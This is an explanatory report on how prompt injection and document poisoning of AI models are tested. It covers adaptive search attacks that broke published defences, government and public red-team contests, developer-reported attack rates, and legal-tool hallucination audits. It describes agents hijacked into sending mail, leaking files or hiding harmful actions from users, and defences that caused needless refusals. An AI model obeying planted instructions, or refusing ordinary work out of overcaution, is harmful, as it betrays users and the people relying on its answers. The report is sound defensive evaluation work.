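Most of these experiments assume that the attacker knows the question. According to Xu and colleagues, 14 of the 15 evaluation studies in their survey mainly use questions or targets fixed in advance. An applicant can guess what a caseworker will ask about a trip abroad but not the exact words, though an approximate guess may be enough. When Chang and colleagues reworded the questions, retrieval of the planted documents fell by less than ten percentage points on most collections. Rewording reduced soft failures on Natural Questions only from 97% to 91%. In both cases a program or model wrote full, grammatical paraphrases, and a caseworker who types "abroad max HS??" might get quite different results.

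Other researchers vary questions and documents without an attacker, to see how well an assistant handles ordinary flaws in them. One large benchmark has 48,295 questions about 527 finance, economics and policy documents, many of which go out of date quickly. The researchers altered the questions, the documents and the search results, and counted how often the assistant stayed correct or recovered. Assistants were surprisingly sensitive to these changes, especially on questions that require facts from more than one passage. A caseworker's question about a student who goes abroad during the holidays also requires this. Because nobody selects the most damaging alterations, these tests measure everyday reliability rather than resistance to attack.

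A larger omission is that the poisoning experiments ignore access rights and let the assistant retrieve any document in the collection for any question. At the agency, a filter makes a letter in a North district case file visible only to caseworkers in that district, which limits how many people the letter can mislead, provided the permissions are correct. The laboratory rates therefore overstate how often an applicant could change the answers that the whole agency receives. They may be about right for an applicant who wants to influence a single claim, because the caseworker handling it can read the letter.

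The language models are also older than those now in use. The most recent ones named in these experiments, such as Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in 2025. A newer model may be better at detecting that a letter contradicts the official guidance, which would lower the last of the three rates. It would not change what the search returns unless it also rewords the caseworker's question before searching. If the agency replaces its language model but keeps the same index and embedding model, it should therefore repeat the tests of what the assistant does with a planted letter. It can keep its earlier measurements of how often the search finds such a letter only if the search still receives the same questions.

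## Fixed attacks compared with attackers who adapt

When the agency replaces its language model, the simplest retest is to upload last year's hostile letters again. A good score would show only that the new model resists those letters, and an applicant whose letter fails can write a different one. Several research teams have measured how much difference this makes by testing the same system against fixed attacks and against attackers who adapt.

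### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of them guard against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce something harmful.

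All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the system's response, keeps the most promising texts and uses them to write the next ones. The researchers ran this loop with four kinds of search. Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to calculate which tokens to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that score well. Evolutionary search has a language model write variations on the best earlier attempts. For the fourth, more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand in a public contest.

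These methods need different kinds of access. Gradient search requires access to the model's inner workings. The reinforcement-learning attacker had access to the system's outputs and the part of each paper that explains the defence, and its scores were based on the probabilities the model assigned to particular words. Evolutionary search used the system's outputs and, against filters, the filter's confidence score. The researchers assumed ample computing power throughout. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

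Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an AI agent encounters planted instructions. AgentDojo's own fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The results for individual models vary more. In the table, MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to ignore planted instructions.

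| Model | Added defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median tries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
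| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

The 1% figure comes from adding Spotlighting to a model that already resisted the fixed attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate stayed below 95% for both defences. The fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, both with no added defence and with each of the seven defences tested, so a buyer who relied on it would have thought all eight set-ups equally safe. Adaptive search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time against the same eight set-ups.

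The fixed attack was a single template, while the adaptive search had up to 800 tries at each scenario, so some of the gap may come from the extra tries alone.

### New attacks on tasks held back from the attackers

A US government test better separates the effect of adaptation from that of persistence. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, the testers developed new attacks against the agent on a random sample of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated workplace, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

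The testers had not tuned the new attack on the held-back tasks, so the increase can't be explained by retrying each task until something worked. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which simulate travel booking, banking and a messaging service. An attacker may therefore succeed without knowing much about the particular system.

CAISI measured the effect of repetition separately by trying attacks for five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program or emailing out a login code, 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have worked within 25 tries, so some must have been much harder to carry out than others. The average also combines very different harms. An attack that stole the user's largest files rarely worked, but it would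 do far more damage than one that sent an innocuous email. The agency would want separate rates for a leaked address and a stray note on a case file.

### Letting each result choose the next test

Both of those projects aimed to break a particular defence or model. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to general testing, where the tester doesn't know in advance which kind of failure to look for. One model writes a test, the system under test responds, and another model judges the response. The program stores the verdict and uses it to decide what to test next.

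It begins by testing every category of risk once. After that, it often chooses a category by Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited budget between known weaknesses and unexplored ones. For a category r with f failures in n tests, the program draws a random number

θᵣ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose the agency's assistant has repeated false rules in six of ten tests and leaked files in one of ten, and nobody has tested its tools. The draws average 58% for false rules, 17% for leaks and 50% for tools. The program will mostly test false rules and tools, but will sometimes return to leaks. A separate rule makes it vary the setting, language or format, so that it doesn't keep rewording one successful test.

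One experiment tested only Kimi K2.6. Replaying stored prompts unchanged produced failure rates of 0% to 5.5%, depending on the judge. The adaptive program produced rates of 8% to 77%, depending on which of seven models wrote the tests and which judged them. The choice of test writer mattered most. The failure rate averaged 58% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and 13% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. A low failure rate from an adaptive test may therefore mean only that the model writing the tests was a weak attacker.

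The researchers say these rates don't show how often failures occur in real use, because the program is designed to return to weak spots. They ran each pairing of models once and give no confidence intervals. The adaptive program both rewrites the stored prompts and learns from results, so the comparison combines two changes. A third test condition, with new prompts written without using earlier results, would have shown how much the learning contributed. Many of the failures were invented facts or needless refusals, which an attacker may have no interest in causing.

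### Why the gap is so wide

One cause is that developers fit their defences to known attacks. A comparison of Llama 3.3 70B with MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of it, shows this clearly. The retraining reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but reduced adaptive search's only from 100% to 96%.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why such defences fail in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. Most of them in effect check whether a retrieved text resembles a known injection, so an attacker can evade them by keeping the same goal and changing the wording until the text no longer resembles one.

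Training on attacks that another model generates doesn't necessarily solve this. When He and colleagues tried it, the attacking model found two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them. The retrained model resisted those templates better, but the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Publishing a test suite adds to the problem, because its attacks can end up in training data. Nasr and colleagues note that many defences use specific attack examples in their design, and that the available collections are small enough to make overfitting likely. A developer can overfit to known attacks without meaning to cheat, since they are the obvious material for teaching a model to resist. The score then partly measures how much of the suite the model has memorised.

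Even a second set of prewritten attacks can give a much worse result. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, trained two small IBM models to carry out only instructions that a special notation points to. After training, planted instructions succeeded 0.02% to 5.6% of the time on two published benchmarks. In a separate exercise by the company's security team, which used different starting texts, the rate was about 15% on one model and 20% on the other. Without the training, the rate in that exercise was at least 97%, so the training helped a great deal, but a buyer who saw only the benchmark results would expect too much protection.

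The remaining cause is feedback. If attackers learn only whether each attempt succeeded, they have little to guide them until one does. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second model rate every attempt from 1 to 10, so that the search could build on near misses. Their attack on Data Sentinel, a defence that checks for tampering with a secret test phrase, scored badly at first. Midway through training it found a few texts that partly worked, and then improved quickly.

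Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works. MELON, another of the 12, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Against one model with this defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% with full knowledge of it. Keeping the defence secret therefore gave some protection, but far too little to rely on.

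### Defences that made attackers work harder

Some newer defences have done considerably better against people who adapt their attacks. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to prioritise instructions from the system's operator, then the developer, then the user, and finally text from tools. During training, an attacking model could see how the current version responded and revise its attack, so the attacks became harder to resist as GPT-5 Mini improved.

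The researchers then hired 127 people across the United States to attack the models. The testers could refine their attacks as they went, and those who succeeded at a task shared a bounty, usually $510. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the retrained one, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked the retrained model's answers. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the retrained model and 33 against the original, so the lower success rate doesn't reflect a loss of interest.

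This is good evidence of a real improvement, though the test conditions were favourable. The tasks tested simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN, and belonged to the same 19 types the model had trained on. The rates also seem to be for one tester working on one task, and most tasks had 17 testers per system. If each tester had an independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Some tasks were probably much harder than others, which would lower that figure, but for an agency with thousands of applicants, the best attacker matters more than the average one.

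When Guo and colleagues froze the retrained model and trained an attacking model against it, the attacks rarely worked at first, but their success rate kept rising. The monitor slowed that rise. Against fixed attacks, however, adding safeguards to the retrained model helped little and sometimes made it less robust. A team that tested only fixed attacks might therefore have removed the monitor, even though it helped against attackers who adapt.

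He and colleagues propose a defence called RETA, in which the model reasons before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. To avoid training on two templates again, they reward the attacking model for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding. They tested RETA on two small models with six adaptive attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other, and no single attack's success rate reached 10%.

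Those averages partly reflect weak attackers. Without a defence, the same six attacks succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time on average, even though the researchers had chosen cases in which the undefended models were vulnerable. The strongest attack, evolutionary search, gives a better idea of what RETA contributes. On one model, it succeeded in 23 of 40 cases without a defence and 3 of 40 with RETA. That is a large reduction, but 3 successes in 40 are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 18%.

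The remaining failures would matter to the agency. Sometimes the model reasoned that an instruction was untrustworthy but carried it out anyway. At other times it refused to use information the task required because the information came from an outside source. This second failure could prevent the assistant from summarizing an applicant's letter for a caseworker.

### What developers publish

System cards, the documents developers publish with new models, now include results for planted instructions. The figures below for Anthropic's models come from VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Those for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

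| Model | Attack | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injection while coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injection through a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1, then 200 | 17.8%, then 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Injection while coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
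| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in content the agent processes | Rate per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red | Rate per attempt | 0.05% | TechRepublic |

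Within a single test, the newer models do better, some by a large margin. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. If those scenarios count as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

Comparisons between tests are much less reliable. Injection attacks during coding succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 2.09% of the time against the newer Opus 4.8. Either the newer model was easier to attack or the attacks had improved, and we can't tell which from these two figures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden instructions succeeded about 75 times as often as direct attacks, so the 0.05% rate for direct attacks is not a useful guide for an agency worried about uploaded letters. TechRepublic also points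 out that OpenAI's percentages aren't the probability of a breach in real use.

A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on the number of attempts, as the graphical-interface results for Opus 4.6 show. A low attack success rate per attempt can also hide scenarios where the model is weak, as in the coding test of Opus 5 described earlier. The Google results from Nasr and colleagues are for an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on it succeeded in every scenario when it had no added defence.

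None of these tests used the agency's documents or search system. In AgentDojo, testers insert the attack text into the result of a tool call, so the rates cover only the last of the three stages a hostile letter must pass. The rates also leave out planted falsehoods.

### Impossible to break, or expensive to break

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have ample computing power, so a supplier could object that no housing applicant has the resources of an AI laboratory. The researchers say they aimed to test whether each defence works, without measuring how hard it is to break. They defend this as normal practice in security, where a defence that someone can break in a day on rented machines doesn't count as secure.

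Their own results weaken the objection, because evolutionary search rarely needed its full budget. Successful attacks took a median of 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and defence, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries. These medians leave out the scenarios the search never broke, so they understate how hard the stronger systems are to attack. Still, a determined amateur could easily make a hundred tries using a program to write them.

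The objection is stronger when it concerns feedback. An applicant who can upload only five letters and never sees the caseworker's screen can't run this kind of search on the agency's assistant, and would have to practise on a similar product. CAISI's attacks succeeded in settings they weren't designed for, which suggests that practising elsewhere can help. The agency can test how often letters developed on another system still work on its own.

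Suppliers also need to make clear whether they are claiming that nobody can break the assistant. Tests in which every attack fails can't prove that claim, and only the system's design can support it. For example, some agents decide which tools to use before they read any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most scenarios. The protection is narrow, since many tasks require the agent to read a document before deciding what to do. At the agency, an attacker could not make an assistant that planned its steps in advance add a note to a case file, but the assistant could still give the wrong limit.

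A more modest claim is that breaking the assistant takes a measurable number of attempts. MetaSecAlign's training hardly reduced the share of scenarios that adaptive search eventually broke, but it raised the median number of attempts from 14 to 37. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the success rate per attempt was 1.5% against the original model, 0.4% against the retrained one and 0.2% with the monitor, or roughly 67, 250 and 500 attempts per success.

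Whether needing 500 attempts would deter an attacker depends on what they want. An applicant hoping for a few more weeks of payments may give up after three letters, while someone searching for a former partner's protected address may keep going for months. The agency could ask suppliers for the success rate after one, five and 500 attempts, both when the attacker sees the replies and when they don't. The rate after five attempts without replies would apply to its applicants, and the rate after 500 attempts with replies would be more relevant to a caseworker who probes other districts' files and sees every answer.

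## Public red-team competitions

LLMail-Inject was a public contest that researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere ran in 2024 and 2025. Entrants wrote emails to a simulated user whose assistant reads the inbox and can send mail, and tried to make the assistant send a message the user hadn't asked for. They were in a similar position to an applicant who uploads a letter to the agency and never sees what the assistant does with it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 distinct prompts.

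### An inbox with its defences switched on

The contest had four levels. In the first, the user asked for a summary of the two most recent emails, one of which was the attacker's. In the second, the user asked about the ten most recent, with the attacker's in the middle. In the third, the user asked about a named project and a search returned the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker's email had to rank among them. In the fourth, the attacker also had to get the assistant to copy a profit forecast from another email into the message it sent.

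Each level had five defence set-ups: four used a single defence, and the fifth combined them all. Spotlighting marks untrusted text. Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier, looks for injections in the wording of an email. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails to detect a change of task. The fourth defence was a judge, a language model told to flag injections. Attackers could target two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini, which brought the total to 40 sub-levels.

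The organisers told entrants how the search worked, what counted as success and how each defence operated. After every submission, entrants learned which stages their email had passed, and failed attempts carried no penalty. They couldn't see the assistant's replies, its system prompt, Spotlighting's exact markers or the name of the email tool. An applicant would know less about the agency's filters and wouldn't learn which stages a submission had passed.

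In the first phase, entrants submitted 370,724 emails. About 362,000 of these reached the model, and 180,000 of those went undetected. Of the undetected emails, 7,200 triggered the email tool, and 3,000 (0.8% of all submissions) triggered it with the right address and content. The high share of emails that reached the model is not very informative, because the first two levels always included the attacker's email and entrants knew the topic of the other two.

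The model called the tool for 19% of the emails that the defences detected, but for only 4% of those they missed. Across all retrieved emails, 6.7% produced a fully correct tool call and half escaped detection. Multiplying those two rates gives 3.4%, about four times the share of emails that actually did both. The agency should therefore test its filter and its model together, on the same letters.

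### How the defences compared

Success per submission is a poor way to compare these defences, because teams often worked on one sub-level until an attack succeeded and then reused it elsewhere. If a team needs 500 tries to solve one sub-level and then solves another in five by reusing the attack, the second will look a hundred times easier even if it isn't. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams attempting a sub-level that eventually solved it. The table shows that share for the fourth level with GPT-4o mini.

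| Defence | Teams that got through | Average submissions before a team's first success, all levels | Tool-triggering emails detected in a later rerun | Ordinary emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported | Does not detect | Does not detect |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% | 4–6% |
| Model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5% |
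| All combined | 17% | Not reported | 99.8% | 10% |

The judge detected 99.4% of the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool when they were rerun against it, yet a third of the teams that attacked it at this level got past it. Both figures can be right because entrants had written many of those emails with other defences in mind, whereas a team facing the judge could keep revising an email until it passed. A supplier who quotes only the detection rate omits the teams' success rate, which matters more against a persistent attacker.

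Combining the defences helped most. In the second phase, which used only the first two levels, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them. No team then beat GPT-4o mini with all the defences active. This result is more convincing because points for a sub-level shrank by 15% with each team that solved it, which gave teams good reason to attempt the unsolved ones. But even if 50 independent teams had tried and failed, the 95% upper bound on the next team's chance of success would be about 6%. The organisers also changed several defences at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

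The attackers had improved too. The original text classifier detected 60% of the tool-triggering emails from the first phase but only 43% of those from the second.

Stacking defences also causes false alarms. At the competition's settings, the combined defences flagged 10% of 1,000 emails from the Enron archive, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for a deployed system. Business emails often contain instructions to their readers, as do applicants' letters. If the agency held back one letter in ten, some applicants would wait longer for their money.

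Two other results show how a convenient test can mislead. GPT-4o mini was hardest to attack at the first level, where it read only two emails, so a test that pairs a hostile document with one other could underestimate the risk when a search returns ten. Spotlighting seemed to stop almost every attack on Phi-3 when the model read many emails, but the researchers suspect that the model couldn't process the marked-up text properly. Testing it with a harmless request would have helped to show whether Spotlighting was blocking the attacks or preventing the model from working.

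### The same emails on later models

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on models that entrants had never targeted and counted unauthorised tool calls. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 set to reason at length. They succeeded 32% of the time on MetaSecAlign 70B, which its developers trained to ignore planted instructions.

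The researchers contrast these results with rates below 5% on older benchmarks. That figure fits MetaSecAlign, which scored below 5% on AgentDojo, and GPT-5, which scored at most 0.2% on the agent benchmarks they cite. It fits GPT-4o less well, because older attacks succeeded against it about 20% of the time on two benchmarks. The GPT-5 result is the most striking, because a buyer who saw only the older scores would have thought the problem nearly solved.

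All four of these models are now old. To test two newer ones, the researchers had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks into 12 types of technique and write 500 new emails based on them. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4 mini (18%) and ten on GPT-5.2 (2%). These rates aren't comparable with the replay, because the emails were different and nobody revised the ones that failed. They suggest that GPT-5.2 is harder to attack than GPT-5.4 mini, but they don't show how often a person who kept revising failed emails would succeed against it.

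### Two contests with many models

The security firm Gray Swan has run contests that compare models instead of defences. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in the first contest, held in March and April 2025. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. Entrants succeeded more than 62,000 times and shared $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges gave the first verdicts, and the UK AI Security Institute ruled on appeals.

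Entrants could attack directly through the chat or indirectly through outside material such as a log file. Zou and colleagues report success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The indirect rate is more relevant to an agency whose assistant reads letters from strangers.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The contest covered only indirect attacks, across 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and give the user a final reply that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, an assistant marks an email about an important contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user has little chance of noticing the omission.

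Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By type of work, the rates were 4.8% for agents using ordinary tools, 3.1% for those operating a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. As in the first contest, entrants successfully attacked every model at least once.

### How a model can score 0.5% and still be broken

The success rate in a competition is the number of successes divided by all attempts, including first drafts, casual tests and ideas with little chance of working. In LLMail-Inject, fewer than half of the submissions contained a new prompt, partly because Phi-3 answered inconsistently, so teams resubmitted emails that had failed. Entrants also sent harmless text to see how the defences would respond.

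The choice of denominator can change the reported success rate fourfold. In the second Gray Swan contest, entrants could try an attack, read the reply and decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 of their attempts, and the success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues report the per-attempt rate, after removing exact duplicates. In the first contest, the overall rate was about 3.4% per attempt, but Zou and colleagues, who define the rate per user session, report 12.7%.

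A model can have a low attack success rate and still fail often if it receives thousands of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% comes from about 12,000 attempts, so roughly 60 succeeded, across 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. In the first contest, success rates per attempt ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, according to Gray Swan (2025), yet entrants made every model fail in all 44 scenarios. The model with the lowest rate failed 1,613 times.

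Rates per attempt also hide differences between attackers. Five entrants in that contest tied for first with 924 unique breaks each. If a unique break means a new pairing of model and scenario, each broke 95% of the 968 possible pairings. The average entrant's failures lower a model's rate but don't protect it against attackers as skilled as those five.

The rules also influence what people try. The first Gray Swan contest gave prizes for the number of breaks, for speed and for being first, which rewarded entrants for quickly reusing a working attack on other models. Models added late then faced attacks that entrants had already refined, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the rate for OpenAI's o3. LLMail-Inject gave larger rewards for hard sub-levels and explained its defences, which encouraged attacks tailored to them. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that a product's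 reputation would neither attract nor deter attackers.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. Entrants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew which action to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But the bound isn't mathematical, because a more skilled attacker, or one who could send several messages in turn, might succeed more often than the entrants did. The researchers advise against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments.

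The ranking of models is more useful than their attack success rates. Most models in the second contest had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the order stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. An agency could reasonably prefer a model with a 0.5% rate to one with an 8.5% rate under the same rules, but it couldn't infer that one malicious letter in 200 would succeed against its own assistant.

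Many successful attacks may exploit only a few weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) reports an experiment with two automated attack tools. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but a model retrained on the larger set resisted new attacks less well than one retrained on the smaller set. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the first model in 19 of 40 tasks and the second in 11 of 40. The researchers think this happened because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. Human competitors do this too. In the second Gray Swan contest, one person wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template.

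### Which attacks carry over to other models

That template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. To measure how often attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

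The US government's account, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, also concludes that attacks which succeed against robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. CAISI suggests that the attacks that transfer most widely may exploit common weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first contest. They also found that models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

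The evidence for the direction of transfer is good, but the exact percentages are less certain. Only 44 of the rerun attacks came from Opus 4.5. Entrants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, which may make attacks seem to transfer more easily than they do. Some attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model the attacks had originally worked on.

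An applicant who practises attacks on another product is therefore more likely to succeed against the agency's if the other product's model is more robust. For the same reason, testers can try attacks that have beaten the most robust models available to them. If they try only attacks that beat a less robust model, a clean result on a more robust one is nearly worthless. Changing supplier may also protect the agency less than it hopes, particularly if the new model is less robust.

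Attacks can also carry over to other tasks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues placed the LLMail-Inject emails in a data file for a coding agent built on GPT-4o, 37% succeeded, compared with 58% in the email assistant. When another model rewrote successful emails for new goals, the new versions made GPT-4o upload a file 28% of the time and delete a calendar entry 45% of the time.

### What a crowd adds, and what it can't test

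An internal team of five can't reproduce the range of people a contest attracts. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and an organisation rarely knows in advance who those people are. Offering prizes and letting anyone enter help to find them. A contest also has the same people attack many models at once, which few buyers could arrange.

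Automated attackers have weakened the first of these advantages. OpenAI tested its attacking model, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on a replica of the second Gray Swan contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. But OpenAI only uses GPT-Red internally, so an agency can't use it.

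Contests also supply attacks for benchmarks that testers can run on new models. Gray Swan launched a public tracker of model safety on December 1 and says its contests help it identify new techniques and build benchmarks (Gray Swan, 2026). Within 15 attacks, hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. For an agency choosing a model now, these figures are more useful than the 2025 rankings, since none of the leading models in those contests is still the newest of its line.

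No public contest has tested the agency's assistant. In LLMail-Inject, the search covered a small set of invented emails and the user's question was fixed. In the second Gray Swan contest, the organisers put the attacker's text directly into material the agent was about to read, so the rates don't measure whether a search would find that text. Neither contest tested whether one district's caseworkers could see another's files. LLMail-Inject counted only messages sent, and the second Gray Swan contest mostly counted harmful actions, so their rates don't show how often an assistant would repeat a false twelve-week limit.

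The agency can still use the contests. The LLMail-Inject emails and most of the defences are public, so testers could rewrite a varied sample of the emails as applicants' letters and upload the letters to the staging copy. The testers would have to write the letters containing false rules from scratch.

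## Audits and reported vulnerabilities of assistants in public use

Contest organisers build or configure the assistants that entrants attack, so to learn how a product performs for paying customers, someone outside the company has to test the product itself. These testers usually can't see its instructions, search settings or index. In most such audits, they ask questions and count the wrong answers. Security researchers instead look for a single way for an outsider to reach private data.

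### Legal research tools

LexisNexis has advertised its assistant for lawyers as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) checked claims like this in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting 202 questions to three products that answer from legal documents. Two of them, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search cases and statutes. The third, Ask Practical Law AI from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, searches only articles by the company's lawyers.

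The researchers preregistered the study by publicly filing their questions before running them, so they couldn't quietly drop the ones the products answered well. Eighty questions covered general legal research, 70 covered law that differs between courts or has changed, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 rested on a false premise.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. LexisNexis's claim uses a much narrower definition, under which an answer passes if its link leads to a real document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

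| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 18% | About 47% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Across all 202 questions, Ask Practical Law AI seems about as safe as Lexis+ AI, but only because it rarely gave a complete answer. Nearly half of the complete answers it did give were wrong.

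Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers have more statements that can be wrong, and one wrong statement was enough to count the whole answer as a hallucination. This scoring seems fair to lawyers, who have to check the whole answer, but the resulting rates don't measure how often each product's individual statements are wrong.

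Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw product. In a statement in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the company said that the researchers had used Practical Law for a purpose it wasn't meant for, and that Westlaw's product was the right tool. The company had turned down three requests for access to that product. It granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers found that the Westlaw product hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools.

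### False premises and ordinary mistakes

The 22 false-premise questions tested whether the products would accept a user's mistake. One was a request for a case showing that negligent government action can violate the right to due process. Lexis+ AI replied that intentional interference can violate it but negligence can't, and cited cases in support.

In the journal version of the study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report that Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw product often corrected the mistake in these questions, while Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer the great majority of them. The marking was more generous here than elsewhere, because a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the search had found no relevant sources. With only 22 questions, even a product that handled them all correctly could have a true failure rate of up to 13%, by the same 95% bound as before.

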